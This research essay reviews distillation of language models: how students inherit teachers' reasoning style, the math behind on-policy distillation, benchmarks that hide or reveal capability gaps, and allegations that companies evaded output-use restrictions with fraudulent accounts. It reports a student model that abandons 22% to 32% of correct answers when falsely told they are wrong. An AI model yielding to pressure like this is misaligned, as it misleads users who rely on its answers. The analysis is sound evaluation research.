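Before training, every Qwen3-8B trace contained a phrase that signals backtracking, such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". Only 11% of the traces from its teacher, Kimi K3, contained one. After training on those traces, the student backtracked in 13% of its own, and the two later stages raised this only to 15%. The researchers had shown Kimi K3 the product and asked for 150 to 300 words in a fixed format, which left little to reconsider. The student learned to reason in the same direct way, although it was not shown the product.

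Asking the student to think for longer did not make up for this. When it was told to work carefully and at length, the average length of its traces after the first stage grew from 488 to 651 tokens, but its accuracy did not improve at any stage. When the researchers asked it to consider alternatives, it used backtracking phrases 2.4 times as often, but its accuracy again did not improve.

The researchers also returned each answer to the student with a comment that had nothing to do with whether the answer was right. They measured the change in accuracy against a neutral request to review the answer:

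| Comment | After the teacher's traces | After its own correct attempts | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| There may be an issue | −0.3 points | −0.7 | −2.1 |
| An evaluator marked it incorrect | −3.2 | −3.7 | −8.7 |
| The answer is incorrect | −3.7 | −4.1 | −9.2 |

When told it was wrong, the student gave up 22% to 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its incorrect ones. After the neutral request, it had given up 3% to 6% of its correct answers. The student could not reread its reasoning because the chat format passes on only the earlier answer, but it could work the problem out again.

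More than half of the 9.2-point loss appeared during preference training, when the teacher no longer took part, so imitation is not the main cause. Preference training made the student more accurate but also easier to talk out of a correct answer. The two stages without the teacher added few new solutions. In these tests, they raised accuracy on a single attempt by about 13 points, but the share of reactions solved at least once in nine attempts by only about 4 points.

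All these behavioural tests used the smaller student, so they don't show whether the larger one is equally easy to sway. The count of backtracking phrases is also a rough measure that nobody has checked against human judgement.

### Long traces and hard problems

The chemistry student became briefer because its teacher was brief. Most reasoning teachers write long traces, and their students learn to do the same. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether such students also learn when a long trace is worthwhile, in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*. The first Chinese phrase in the title refers to someone who copies the way people walk in the city of Handan and forgets their own way of walking.

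The team gave six kinds of reasoning problem to DeepSeek-R1, its six students and six ordinary chat models of the same sizes and families. For each problem, they compared the length of a model's trace with the time people took to solve it. The average correlation between the logarithms of the two was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.53 for the chat models and 0.34 for the students. The students therefore used extra tokens less selectively than models that were never trained on R1's traces.

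Hu and colleagues conclude that students lengthen their base models' output by a fixed factor of about 2.44, whatever the difficulty, but this is inconsistent with their own correlations. Multiplying every length by 2.44 would add the same constant to every logarithm and leave the correlation at 0.53. The factor comes from a line fitted across the six pairs of models, using the number of tokens per correct answer, so it describes how models differ from each other, not how one model treats easy and hard problems. The chat models are also imperfect baselines, because DeepSeek did not build all of the students from them.

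The fall in correlation still suggests that the students copied the length of R1's traces better than their timing. But the students also solved more problems than the chat models, so the results show some of both mimicry and mastery, which the paper's title presents as alternatives. Average accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.0%, with the largest gain on syllogisms, from 83.9% to 96.4%.

Students also pick up habits other than length. In *ReJump*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned reasoning traces into diagrams of calculations, checks and returns to earlier steps, and found that distilled models inherited such patterns from their teachers. A check that helps a strong teacher may help a weak student less. Boizard and colleagues found that their students' traces were 1.5 to 2 times as long when the final answer was wrong as when it was right. Long traces were more often a sign of trouble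 than of thoroughness, because the smaller models often restated the problem or followed dead ends.

### Whether stronger teachers make better students

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reported that small students often learned more from shorter traces or smaller teachers than from long traces or large teachers. The gap was wider for base models than for models tuned to follow instructions, and narrower for models with extra training in mathematics. The study suggests that a lack of subject knowledge may prevent small students from learning from strong reasoners.

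Kajitsuka and colleagues reran these experiments and added a comparison with the student's score before distillation, which the original study had left out. In most cases, training on either teacher's traces had made the student worse. The students were recent Qwen models that could already do much of the mathematics, so the original study was largely comparing how much each teacher's traces harmed them. The original study had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved. That isolates the effect of a trace's style, but it removes a strong teacher's main advantage, which is supplying correct traces for harder problems.

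The researchers then chose 15 tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems. They trained the students on every problem each teacher had solved. Distillation worked on 11 tasks, and in eight of those, small students still did better with the smaller teacher. A comparison of short and long traces showed the same pattern in only two of ten tasks. When one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's.

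Kajitsuka and colleagues present this as a practical correction and accept that the gap exists. Their results come mostly from single runs on small test sets. The missing baseline is still a serious problem for the earlier study, because a developer would want to know whether distillation helps at all before asking which teacher is best.

The effect can also appear in much larger students. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a study from September, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about long documents. The researchers changed names and numbers in the documents so that a teacher could not answer from memory. All of the teachers received the same questions:

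| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 |

The strongest teacher's student scored lowest, but only by a tenth of a point. The gap of about 3 points between the Kimi and Qwen students is more meaningful, and the Qwen teacher belongs to the same model family as the students. The effect of the teacher may not last, since the GLM and Qwen students scored 24.5 and 24.6 on this test after further reinforcement learning.

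The training also helped the Qwen teacher's student with quite different tasks. Its score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, rose from 47.4 to 63.8, but its score on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, fell from 20.9 to 18.7. The traces had taught the student to work from a supplied document rather than from memory.

### Rewriting traces in the student's own manner

Wang tested the effect of familiarity more directly by keeping the teacher's answers and changing only the reasoning. The teacher was Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Wang trained a separate Qwen model to write a trace for a given question and answer in the style of Qwen models, then trained a second model to distinguish these traces from real Qwen traces and used its classifications to improve the first. Each student was a copy of Qwen3.5-9B-Base trained on 5,000 examples.

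| Traces and answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's traces and answers | 64.6 | 52.4 |
| Rewritten traces, Fable 5's answers | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Traces and answers from Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0 | 24.6 |

Training on the rewritten traces produced higher scores than training on Fable 5's own, by 3.7 points on HumanEval+ and 7.1 on MBPP+. Wang suspects that a student learns more easily from reasoning in a familiar style. The evidence for an advantage is better on MBPP+, where the rewritten traces led all five times Wang tested the students during training. On HumanEval+, 3.7 points correspond to six of 164 problems, and Fable 5's traces had led by 10 points earlier in training. Wang trained each student only once.

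The explanation doesn't easily account for the Qwen3.8-Max result. That model belongs to the student's family, so its traces should have been as familiar as any, yet the student trained on them did far worse and often fell into loops. A familiar style evidently isn't enough when the answers come from a different teacher. The rewritten traces may also have helped for reasons unrelated to style. For example, the model that wrote them knew the answer in advance and could reason directly toward it.

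Wang also tested the students on three multiple-choice benchmarks of science and general knowledge. Scores on each benchmark differed by at most 1.6 points across five training sets, including two with answers from an OpenAI model. This fits the idea that students learn methods from traces more readily than they learn facts, but the test is weak because the training examples were programming sessions and the students answered the multiple-choice questions without reasoning first.

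### Grading the student's own attempts

Rewriting a trace may make it easier to learn from, but the student still trains on text it did not write. If the student makes a mistake in the third line of a calculation, the teacher's correct traces contain no example of how to continue from it. As *Decomposed On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) explains, a student too weak to reproduce its teacher's reasoning may also produce implausible arguments by joining parts of different solutions with improbable steps.

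On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the training text. The teacher then reads each attempt and provides its own probabilities for every next token. In the words of *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student "determines where supervision is evaluated". The usual loss is

L = Σₜ Σₖ p(k | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log [ p(k | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / q(k | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

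where y is the student's own attempt, p is the student's probability for each possible next token k, and q is the teacher's. Researchers call this reverse KL. Ordinary imitation corresponds to forward KL, in which p and q change places.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, worked out what this method passes on. The knowledge was 25 tables that each gave a random digit for every pair of digits, so a student that had never seen a table could only guess its entries. The skill was combining several look-ups in the right order. In a chain such as ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d, each step uses the previous result. In a tree such as (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), the student has to keep one result while it works out another.

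At first, the students could use only 20 of the 25 tables and solve only chains of look-ups. Some teachers, built from the same model as the student, could also use the other five tables, while others could also solve trees. After on-policy distillation, students averaged 79.1% on tree structures they had never seen, compared with 0.7% when the teacher couldn't solve trees. On the new tables, they averaged only 13.1% for single look-ups and 0.5% for chains.

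The asymmetry comes from the loss. Let zₖ be the student's raw score for the correct token. The slope of each loss with respect to this score determines how strongly training raises it:

reverse KL: pₖ × [ log(pₖ/qₖ) − KL(p‖q) ]
forward KL: pₖ − qₖ

With reverse KL, the slope of the loss is multiplied by pₖ, the student's probability for the token. Suppose the student gives the correct token 0.1% and a wrong one 99.9%, while the teacher gives them 99% and 1%. The slope for the correct token is then about −0.011 under reverse KL and −0.989 under forward KL, so forward KL pushes that token up 86 times as hard. A student trained with reverse KL can therefore learn little about an answer to which it gives almost no probability. In a familiar skill, it usually already gives the correct next step some probability.

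When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11% to 54% for one student and from 33% to 94% for another. Whether the student or the teacher had written the training text made almost no difference to these scores. Student-written text did help with trees, where it made correct solutions more probable in every comparison and raised accuracy in three of four. A hybrid of the two losses did well on both facts and skills.

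Experiments in ordinary language gave similar but weaker results. One teacher that had learned the answers to 809 questions about events of 2026 scored 84.6% on them, but its student fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. A mathematics teacher that scored 43.8% on recent competition problems raised its student from 17.4% to 23.9%, a gain of 13 problems out of 201 that closed about a quarter of the gap. All these teachers were the same size as their students, so the experiments don't test how well a small model can imitate a large one.

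The method has other limits. A teacher may judge less reliably as the student's text moves further from anything the teacher would have written, which *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) calls supervision fidelity decay. Reverse KL also concentrates the student's probability on a few continuations. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) warns that this can remove other correct solutions, so repeated attempts succeed less often. The method also needs the teacher's token probabilities, so it is seldom an option with a commercial teacher.

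### Rewarding a student for passing as its teacher

A teacher can also grade an attempt as a whole. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (October 2026), the teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, only had to estimate the probability that it had written the answer itself. The student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, received the logarithm of that probability as its reward and was trained with the same group method as DeepSeek's model. It was given no answer key and no text written by the teacher.

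This sounds like a recipe for pure mimicry, but accuracy rose in all 12 main runs, three in each of four subjects:

| Subject | Before | After | Fine-tuned on the teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 57.9% | 70.3% | 71.3% |
| School mathematics | 55.7% | 68.8% | 68.6% |
| Programming | 38.8% | 44.3% | 41.6% |
| Database queries | 47.9% | 59.8% | 61.6% |

The researchers looked for the reason by editing 100 correct answers in each subject. Introducing an error, sometimes by changing only one number or operator, lowered the reward by 1.2 to 4.3 units. Adding a harmless opening line changed it by 0.6 to 0.8. The teacher apparently used errors to identify answers it had not written. However, adding one opening line is a mild test of style, and some of the edited answers contradicted their own working, which may have made them easier to detect.

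On questions like these, a student has to be usually right to pass for a much stronger teacher. That isn't true of open-ended prompts, such as a request for a tactful email, so the result doesn't carry over to the ones on which the 2023 students impressed their raters.

Even when answers can be checked, the reward can fail to produce the intended improvement. In a trial with GPT-5 Mini as the teacher, accuracy rose in three subjects but fell by 22.7 points in mathematics. The teacher had identified 85% of the student's answers as its own from the start, so improving could raise the student's reward only a little. The student gradually began writing its final answers in a notation that the scoring program rejected, so at least part of the drop was due to formatting.

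### How far this revises the 2023 conclusion

Gudibande and colleagues thought that better base models and far more imitation data could close the gap to the leading chatbots, and developers have since supplied both. DeepSeek started with base models far better than the first LLaMA and trained them on 800,000 examples, many of them long reasoning traces. The claim that imitation adds little beyond style no longer holds for mathematics, programming and other work with checkable steps.

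The advice to improve the base model has held up better. DeepSeek trained all its Qwen students on the same examples, yet their AIME scores rose from 28.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 72.6% at 32 billion. Some of the new successes also resemble the local imitation that had already worked at Berkeley. The chemistry students, for instance, trained on 40,000 examples of one task, and their results don't show whether they can do anything else.

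The case for teaching facts by imitation has improved least. Tang and Yang's random tables show that a student can memorise facts from its teacher if the loss and the training questions target those facts. A broad collection of traces does not target specific facts, and a student that has learned to reason from such traces can still start from a false premise.

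## Tests that reveal the gap

The best way to find out what a student gained from its teacher is to give the same ground-truth test to the base model, the student and the teacher. Without the base model's score, an evaluator can't separate what the student learned by imitation from what it could already do. Without the teacher's score, it is unclear how much there was left to learn. One number combines all three:

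share of the gap closed = (student − base) / (teacher − base)

A student has closed 100% of the gap if it matches its teacher and 0% if it only matches its base model. The share is negative if the student does worse than its base model.

On Natural Questions, Gudibande and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter base model answered 20% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT answered 31%, a gap of 11 points. Broad imitation lowered the model's score to 15%, so its share of the gap closed was −5/11, or −45%, even though crowd workers rated the imitation model highly. Local imitation raised the score to 27%, closing 7/11 of the gap, or 64%.

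Any fault in the three scores also affects the share, so the doubts about exact-match scoring and the examples in Berkeley's prompts apply to it too. All three models should get the same prompt, as in the experiments by Kajitsuka and colleagues. The share is also unstable when the teacher is barely better than the base model. If the teacher leads by 2 points, an error of 1 point in the student's score moves the share by 50 percentage points.

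*Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* uses a different measure, the transfer gap, which is the teacher's gain from reinforcement learning minus the student's gain from distillation. It compares improvements rather than final scores, so it can be small even when the student still scores far below the teacher.

### A reasoning student on different tests

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports enough scores to calculate the share for a more recent student, OpenThinker3-7B. The team made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million reasoning examples from a larger model, QwQ-32B. They used eight benchmarks to choose the training data and set four others aside until the end.

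| Test | Base model | Student | Teacher | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 70.8 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 69.0 | 78.3 | 85% |
| AIME 2025 (kept aside) | 8.0 | 53.3 | 62.7 | 83% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 24.6 | 53.7 | 65.0 | 72% |
| LiveCodeBench, problems from 2023–24 | 36.2 | 64.5 | 88.6 | 54% |
| LiveCodeBench, newer problems (kept aside) | 16.3 | 51.7 | 67.2 | 70% |
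| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice (kept aside) | 12.7 | 10.2 | 10.3 | – |

The student closed 78% of the gap on average across all twelve benchmarks, far more than the Berkeley students did. But the result depends heavily on the test. On MATH-500 the student looks equal to its teacher, partly because both models solve nine problems in ten. The difference is much larger in programming. On Humanity's Last Exam the teacher scored below the base model, so there was no gap to close, and the 104% that the formula would give is meaningless.

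### Facts from memory

In a closed-book test, a model answers factual questions without documents or a search engine. A confident tone doesn't raise the score, because a program or a person checks the answer against a key. Broad imitation has helped least with factual knowledge, so these tests tend to show the gap clearly. They can exaggerate it if they penalise correct answers for their wording, or hide it if the imitating model was trained on very similar questions.

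Accuracy alone doesn't show what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a company that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of its remaining 40 questions, the first model answers 24 incorrectly and declines 16, while the second answers 2 incorrectly and declines 38. The share of these remaining questions answered incorrectly is 60% for the first model and 5% for the second. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would rank the two models equally.

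Imitation can teach a student to guess, but a high hallucination rate isn't enough to identify an imitation model, because rates also differ enormously among the leading models. In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than either, with 68% of its answers correct at maximum effort, but it was far more likely to guess when it didn't know. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was only 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 70%.

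Confident wrong answers don't show that a model was trained to imitate a stronger one. To learn whether imitation made a model guess more, an evaluator would have to compare how often it and its base model give such answers.

Artificial Analysis also checked whether models did better on the questions it had published. Across 86 models, scores on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points. This makes it unlikely that many models had memorised the public questions.

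### Programs and calculations

When a benchmark runs a model's code against tests that the model hasn't seen, neat comments and a friendly explanation don't help if the output is wrong. The same is true of mathematics problems with a known final answer. SOS-Bench includes tests of both kinds, and the student models that the judge preferred most showed the least knowledge on it.

These tests still depend partly on the form of an answer, because a program has to find the code or the number before it can check it. In the evaluation by Guha and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus scored 76.0% on AIME 2024 but only 0.8% on LiveCodeBench. It often left out the markers that show where code begins, and the scoring program counted these answers as wrong, so the 0.8% understates how well the model can program.

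A checked result can also overstate a model's ability. A faulty program may pass weak tests, and a model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning. Old problems can also inflate scores, because the base model's pre-training data may have included their solutions.

### Problems newer than the model

The simplest protection against memorised solutions is to use problems that nobody had written when the model was trained. Mathematics contests provide a new set every year. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested many small models on AIME 2024 and the newer AIME 2025 and averaged ten runs for each. The table shows four students that learned from reasoning traces and, for comparison, one model that learned by reinforcement learning (RL):

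| Model | 2024: before → after | Gain | 2025: before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 1.5B | 11.3 → 28.7 | 17.4 | 5.7 → 22.3 | 16.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 7B | 20.7 → 52.3 | 31.6 | 8.7 → 39.0 | 30.3 |
| OpenThinker, 7B | 12.3 → 30.5 | 18.2 | 7.3 → 26.0 | 18.7 |
| OpenThinker2, 7B | 12.3 → 53.0 | 40.7 | 7.3 → 41.0 | 33.7 |
| LIMR, 7B (RL) | 20.7 → 30.7 | 10.0 | 8.7 → 7.8 | −0.9 |

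The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student scored 13 points lower on the new problems and its base model scored 12 points lower, so the drop probably reflects a harder contest rather than memorisation. The gain from imitation was almost the same in both years. LIMR's gain, by contrast, disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that gains from reasoning traces carry over to new problems better than most of the reinforcement-learning gains they tested.

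Fresh problems have to be newer than both the teacher and the student. A common precaution is to remove training examples that resemble the benchmark, but *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher's knowledge of a benchmark can reach a student through unrelated text, even sequences of numbers. Searching the student's training data for benchmark questions would miss this kind of transfer.

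### How many questions a comparison needs

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a model's score on such small tests had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs, and that moving the same model to different hardware could change its score by up to 8 points. They recommend at least ten runs. Extra runs average out the model's randomness, but they don't measure how the model would do on other problems.

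The number of questions required is easy to estimate. If two models each answer about 20% of n questions correctly, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / n)

Researchers usually ask for a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, which chance alone would produce about one time in 20. For a difference of five points, this requires

n = 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 490

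questions per model. Even with 490 questions, a study would miss a true five-point difference about half the time. To detect it four times out of five, it would need about 1,000. With 30 questions, the difference would have to be about 20 points. Testing both models on the same questions and comparing them one by one can reduce these numbers.

The large gains of the DeepSeek students pass this test easily. Claims that one student is a few points better than another often don't.

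### Reworded and altered problems

When new problems are scarce, evaluators can change old ones. A model that has memorised a solution, or learned to respond to a familiar phrase, should do worse on the changed version.

*MathRobust-LV* (2025) took 130 difficult competition problems, half from a well-known dataset and half from other past contests, and produced 520 reworded versions. These are the results for five students of DeepSeek-R1:

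| Base family and size | Original problems | Reworded problems | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 58.4 | 48.9 | 9.6 |
| Qwen, 7B | 73.1 | 67.1 | 6.0 |
| Llama, 8B | 65.3 | 65.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen, 32B | 80.0 | 78.9 | 1.1 |
| Llama, 70B | 83.1 | 81.5 | 1.5 |

Only the two smallest students lost much. They are also the only two that DeepSeek built from Qwen's specialized mathematics models, so the weakness may have come from their base models rather than imitation. With only 130 original problems, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

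Guha and colleagues found much larger swings in accuracy on very simple puzzles known as "Alice in Wonderland" problems. They tested each model 100 times on each of six versions of one puzzle, all of which required the same reasoning. OpenThinker-32B, an earlier student model, was right nearly every time on two versions and almost never on another. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less.

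Despite these swings, the students had learned something. Averaged over several such puzzles, most of the 32-billion-parameter students did far better than Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model without reasoning training, which stayed below 20%. QwQ-32B, OpenThinker3's teacher, also fluctuated as much as the students did.

Strong models also lose points when problems change. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote contest problems to make them harder and tested 23 models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4. It measured the relative drop,

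1 − (accuracy on altered problems / accuracy on originals)

which averaged 21.7%. Some of this must reflect the added difficulty. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates the two effects better by making both simple and hard changes to the same problems. On problems from the original dataset's test portion, most models did about as well after a simple change as before. All of them did much worse after a hard one.

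In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large recent model, on 100 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, before and after changes meant to preserve the underlying mathematics. After the deepest kind of rewriting, the model went from right to wrong on 24 of 76 usable problems and from wrong to right on 6. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 700 trials. A milder change lowered its score by 3.5 points, which could be chance.

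A drop in score on altered problems is weak evidence that a model is an imitation. The evidence is stronger when the model's score drops much more than the scores of both its teacher and its base model.

Altered problems can also help locate a weakness. In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) split each problem into steps. When a model failed a problem, they gave it the solution to the first step, then to the first two, and so on until it succeeded. They tested six small models, which weren't chosen as examples of imitation. Models with similar overall scores got stuck at different points, and some could do a step alone but not as part of a longer problem, a weakness that testing each skill separately would have missed.

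### When the test resembles the training data

A student can close the gap on one benchmark without becoming broadly more capable. A benchmark samples a small range of tasks. If the training prompts come from the same range, the student can learn the usual methods, likely answers and required format for those tasks alone. The share of the gap closed can then reach 100%, because it is calculated only from scores on that benchmark.

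An extreme case comes from *OpenThoughts*, where models had to classify US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or impossible to classify. Qwen2.5-7B was right 27.1% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 73.9%. Guha and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 classify 2,000 opinions five times each, kept the answers that agreed with the majority and trained the small model on them. It then scored 81.9%, a gain equal to 117% of the original gap between the two models. The base model had done worse than random guessing among three options, so it had probably not understood the task or the required answer format, which a few thousand examples could fix. The higher score therefore isn't evidence that the small model knew more law than its teacher.

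The developers' choice of benchmarks can have a similar effect. OpenThinker2 beat its predecessor by 22 points on AIME 2024 and 15 on AIME 2025. But Hochlehnert and colleagues found that it did worse on mathematics tests that its developers hadn't included in their announcement, dropping 9 points on OlympiadBench, for example. They suspect that the choice of training data favoured the benchmarks that were included. A fault in the evaluation may also have contributed, since it is odd for a model to improve on very hard problems and get worse on easier ones.

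Moving to other subjects is a stricter check than using new problems of the same kind. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that gains in mathematics from supervised fine-tuning often failed to carry over to other fields, while gains from reinforcement learning did. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, repeated this comparison with more attention to the data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics alone, either by reinforcement learning or on 15,607 correct answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B:

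| Model | Mathematics (average of five tests) | Planning (ACPBench) | Varied reasoning (BBH) | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.7 | 23.3 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.9 | 50.1 | 42.9 | 45.7 |
| Student of Qwen3-14B | 50.3 | 45.3 | 42.1 | 1.1 |

The student matched the other model in mathematics and came close on two of the other tests, but it scored only 1.1% on MMLU-Pro. Random guessing would score about 10%, since each question has up to ten possible answers. The low score suggests that the student rarely gave its answer in a form the scoring program could read. Formatting errors therefore probably explain part of its apparent failure to generalise, and the test made the student look weaker than it was, whereas human raters tend to overrate such models.

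Training on more data recovered most of the lost performance. Reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem, while the student had been trained on only one. When Hou and colleagues trained students on about 138,000 attempts, including many with wrong final answers, the students did about as well on general reasoning as the model trained by reinforcement learning. Students did better still with the best mixture, which took 90% of its examples from that model and 10% from Qwen3-14B. A narrow result may therefore reflect a small or uniform dataset rather than a limit of imitation.

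The same pattern appears in students trained in a more traditional way, to match a teacher's probabilities. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) trained students this way on tasks such as sentiment classification and finding answers in a text. The teacher's lead grew substantially on data unlike the training set. Kannangara and Dutta think students pick up cues, such as sentence length or vocabulary, that happen to predict the right answer in the training data.

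To counter this, they reworded each example in several ways and gave more weight to the ones where the teacher's answer stayed the same. On unfamiliar data, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose 4.3 points over ordinary distillation, and question-answering performance rose 14.9 points. These are narrow tasks, so the gains may not be the same size for chatbots.

### Long tasks with tools

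In a long task, a model works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. These tasks test whether it can plan, notice its mistakes and finish the job. A small difference in how reliably models complete each step can become a large difference in how often they finish the task. If every step has to succeed, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 50-step task 61% of the time, and one that gets 97% right completes it 22% of the time. Real agents can correct some errors, so the difference is usually smaller.

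The best of these tests don't depend on how the model describes its work. EnterpriseOps-Gym, which Artificial Analysis runs, checks the final state of a company's databases. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 unpublished tasks in real software projects and measures whether the project's maintainers would accept the change. But in some tests of long tasks, style can still affect the score. In GDPval-AA v2.1, agents do office work from 44 occupations, and the scores come from blind pairwise comparisons of the results. A well-presented report with a wrong figure could win.

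Direct evidence about students is scarcer here than in mathematics. Most studies test them on short problems, although government evaluators have tested particular models on longer tasks.

### Repeated attempts

Repeated sampling can separate new solutions from greater reliability, because a problem counts as solved if any of a model's k attempts succeeds. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is

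1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem 10% of the time will solve it at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time. If the base model catches up with the student as the number of attempts grows, the student has mainly become more reliable. If it doesn't, the student can probably solve problems that the base model couldn't.

In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter student learned from only 920 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions. On problems from the February 2025 HMMT, a mathematics tournament, the student solved 34.6% on a single attempt and its base model solved 1.9%. Within eight attempts, the student solved 65.0% and the base model 10.0%. The gap widened in percentage points, so the student had gained more than reliability on problems the base model could already solve, at least within eight attempts. However, the training problems came from earlier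 AIME contests, so this is evidence only about competition mathematics.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.7 points higher than its base model with one attempt and 13.5 points higher with ten. A model improved by reinforcement learning scored 9.0 points higher than its starting point with one attempt but only 0.2 points higher with ten.

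Repeated sampling works badly on multiple-choice questions. With four options, eight random guesses include the right answer 90% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so eight random guesses include the right answer less than 1% of the time.

### Answers under pushback

An evaluator can also tell a model that its correct answer is wrong and see whether it gives in. Only the final answer is scored, so a polite reply doesn't improve the result. The test needs a neutral request to review the answer as a control. It should also include wrong answers, since otherwise a model that never changes its mind would get a perfect score. The test measures how stable a student's answers are, but to find the source of any instability, the evaluator also has to test the base model and the teacher. In the chemistry study, most of the instability came from training without the teacher.

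### Which tests hide the gap and which show it

| Test | Effect on the gap between student and teacher | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Votes by non-experts on everyday prompts | Usually hides it | Raters see style and miss errors |
| LLM judge without an answer key | Often hides it | The judge rewards style, or is related to the teacher |
| Benchmark that resembles the training data | Hides it outside that task | A narrow gain looks like broad ability |
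| Benchmark that both models nearly solve | Hides it | Little room is left for a difference |
| Closed-book factual questions | Shows it clearly after broad imitation | Strict wording rules; accuracy alone ignores guessing |
| Code run against hidden tests | Shows it, especially on hard problems | The scoring program can't find the code |
| Mathematics newer than both models | Shows what remains after real gains | Small contests give noisy scores |
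| Altered versions of known problems | Can show it in small students | Strong models lose points too |
| Subjects absent from the training data | Often shows it | Wrong answer format looks like lack of ability |
| Long tasks with tools | Likely to show it, with little direct evidence so far | Some versions rely on pairwise votes |
| Repeated attempts | Separates new solutions from greater reliability | Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions |
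| Pushback on correct answers | Shows unstable answers | Later training may be the cause |

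## Capability claims about models trained on rivals' outputs

When one company accuses another of training a model on its outputs, outsiders usually have no version of that model trained without them, so they lack a baseline score. They can measure how close the model's performance is to that of the accuser's model, but not how much of that closeness comes from copying. American companies and officials made many such accusations against Chinese developers in 2026.

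### What is known about the practice

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, describes how training on American models' answers spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and used 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models.

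Distillation is not illegal, and these researchers published what they did. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around these restrictions. SCSP, a US policy group, reports in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) that Anthropic later accused operators linked to Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more.

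| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot (Kimi models) | over 3.4 million | Work with tools, coding, computer use, images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and work with tools |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

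Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. SCSP points out that nobody has independently verified the counts.

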